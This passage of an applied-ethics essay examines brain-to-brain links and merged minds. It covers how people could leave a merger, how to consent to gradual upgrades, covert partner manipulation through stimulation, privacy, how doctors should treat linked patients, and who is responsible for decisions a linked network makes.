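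The same arrangement could provide an exit. Suppose Anna and Ben have four hours apart each week, and for the other 164 they are Cass. If each got a say in proportion to time, Cass would have nearly 98% of it, and Anna and Ben could never leave without Cass's agreement. If each had one vote, Cass and Ben could force Anna back. Both rules seem wrong, because Anna would have to give up her separate existence whenever she was outvoted. Zohny and Savulescu, writing about less merged couples, say it is unclear why anyone should be compelled to share experiences with another person. By that standard, Anna could leave during her four hours, even though it would end Cass, who might have wanted to continue. People should probably think about this before they merge.

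### Trying a mild link first

Danaher and Petersen's advice to try moderate degrees of merging first is good for people considering a mild link, because it lets them discover practical problems while they can still stop. But switching off the device does not undo everything it did. If two people, Anna and Ben, link and later separate angrily, Ben will still remember what he learned about Anna and may use it against her.

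The results of trials could also mislead other people. Suppose 100 couples try a link, 40 dislike it and disconnect within a year, and 55 of the remaining 60 say they are happy. A survey of linked couples would show 92% satisfaction, although only 55 of the original 100 were satisfied. A fair trial would keep track of the couples who left. It might also require everyone to spend a month unlinked before deciding on an upgrade, so that they didn't judge the link only while it was influencing them. Complete mergers don't allow this comparison, because the people in them never separate again.

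Zohny and Savulescu think a sudden merger could break the direct psychological connections between a person's earlier and later selves, which would be a kind of death, while a gradual merger might preserve them. But a gradual merger also makes it hard to say when the person agreed to merge. A woman who buys 12 upgrades over 12 years can agree to each one without ever being asked whether she wants to join a hivemind.

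Sellers could be required to ask the missing question by warning customers before any upgrade that makes leaving much harder, and letting them decide only while disconnected. Customers would then get something more like the offer from Danaher and Petersen's collective, instead of drifting. This would work only if somebody could identify those upgrades in advance. If each of the 12 upgrades made leaving slightly harder, none would clearly call for a warning. A regulator could instead test, perhaps once a year, whether people still manage without the link, and stop sales of upgrades to those who don't.

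Competition could weaken any rule requiring consent, since people who expect linked rivals to outperform them may feel unable to refuse. A trial is voluntary only if people can get by without taking part.

### Sarah, her partner and the controls

In an example from Zohny and Savulescu, Sarah wears a headband that sends simple messages to her partner, and she can take off her equipment whenever she likes. The couple also use transcranial direct current stimulation, a weak electric current through the scalp, to lift each other's low moods. But whenever Sarah begins to question the relationship, her partner secretly uses the current to make her feel slightly more attached and less willing to take risks. She assumes that her feelings have changed naturally.

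Present equipment is probably too crude for this. The amygdala, one of the areas they mention, lies deep in the brain, where a current through the scalp is weak and hard to aim. But a more precise device could make the manipulation easier. Sarah would still be able to take off the headband at any moment, but she wouldn't leave because her partner would have made sure she didn't want to.

In a deeper merger, one mind might dominate everything the pair say and do, so that the other is "locked out". A doctor talking to the pair might hear only from the dominant partner and not know that the other disagreed.

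Zohny and Savulescu also see a possible advantage in brain links. Coercive control in ordinary relationships is often hard to prove because it leaves little record, but a link could record every signal. The law could require manufacturers to show users how the link is being used and to warn them if a partner uses it without authorisation, though some people would hack the software to avoid this. A log of Sarah's doubts about her relationship would also be valuable to her partner, an employer or the manufacturer, so she would need control over the log as well as the link.

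Loss of privacy could harm people even if nobody misused the link. Sarah might feel constantly watched, and Zohny and Savulescu call for studies of how this would affect mental health. They think existing ethics can handle some of the problems. Suppose two people's minds are partly linked, making them a harmonized pair, and one wants to tell a friend about a shared experience that the other considers private. Zohny and Savulescu compare this to a dispute between two people who took a trip together, and would balance each person's autonomy against the likely benefits and harms. The comparison seems fair if both chose to share the experience. But the link might also reveal what each thinks of the other, which people on a trip can keep to themselves.

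The privacy of people outside the link matters too. Danaher and Petersen imagine encrypted links that let users choose who can contact them and when, which protects those users. But when a grandmother watches a baby's first steps through a parent's eyes, the baby hasn't agreed to be watched, and neither has a neighbour who is in the room.

### One patient or two

The Hastings Center's *The Benign Zombies of Pluribus* remarks that neuroethicists all presuppose many separate brains that somehow generate minds. Zohny and Savulescu think doctors can mostly keep working with this assumption. A doctor can respect and balance the interests of two linked people, as in couples therapy, if those interests can be told apart, and can treat the pair as one patient if they have merged to share one coherent set of beliefs and desires.

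Zohny and Savulescu's intermediate cases are stranger. Suppose two deeply merged people are depressed and agree to take an antidepressant. Which body should take it? Could they leave one body unused and give it all the medicine, to spare the other? If one partner wants the drug and the other refuses, Zohny and Savulescu would start from principles for distributing benefits and burdens fairly. If one wants to separate, they think this may be justified, with some attention to the other's interests, as for conjoined twins who want different things.

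These answers are sensible once the doctor knows what each person wants, but a link can make that hard to find out. If Anna and Ben both say they want to stay linked, the wish may have started with Ben and reached Anna through the link. The doctor could ask each of them again with the link off. If they have merged too far for that, she has to rely on what they tell her together, which would be distorted if one of them dominated the other.

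Zohny and Savulescu limit their discussion to two consenting people. A larger group would make the doctor's job harder, since Anna might have picked up her wish from any of a thousand members, or from a computer that organises their thoughts.

### Who answers for what a linked group does?

If Sarah takes out a large loan while her partner is secretly making her less cautious, most people would put much of the blame on him. But in the large networks that Lyreskog and colleagues describe, members may not know that they are collaborating, and it may be impossible to trace a decision to anyone.

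Suppose 500 people are linked through a program that weighs their judgements and combines them into a decision to close a hospital ward, and a patient dies as a result. Holding each member responsible for 1/500 of the death would be unfair, because some may have opposed the closure and others may not have known they were helping to decide it. On Bratman's account of joint action, the 500 may not have acted jointly.

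The people who ran the program are easier to hold responsible, if they knew what it was deciding and could have stopped it. The network might also be responsible if it is an agent in addition to its members, as in a broad hivemind. But shutting it down as punishment would harm members who had opposed the closure, especially if they had come to depend on the link.

How much blame the members deserve depends partly on whether they could leave. A member who understood what the network was about to do and could easily have objected or disconnected bears some responsibility for taking part, but one who couldn't disconnect, or whose doubts the link had suppressed, bears much less. A company that makes its link hard to leave should therefore bear more of the liability for what its users do together.
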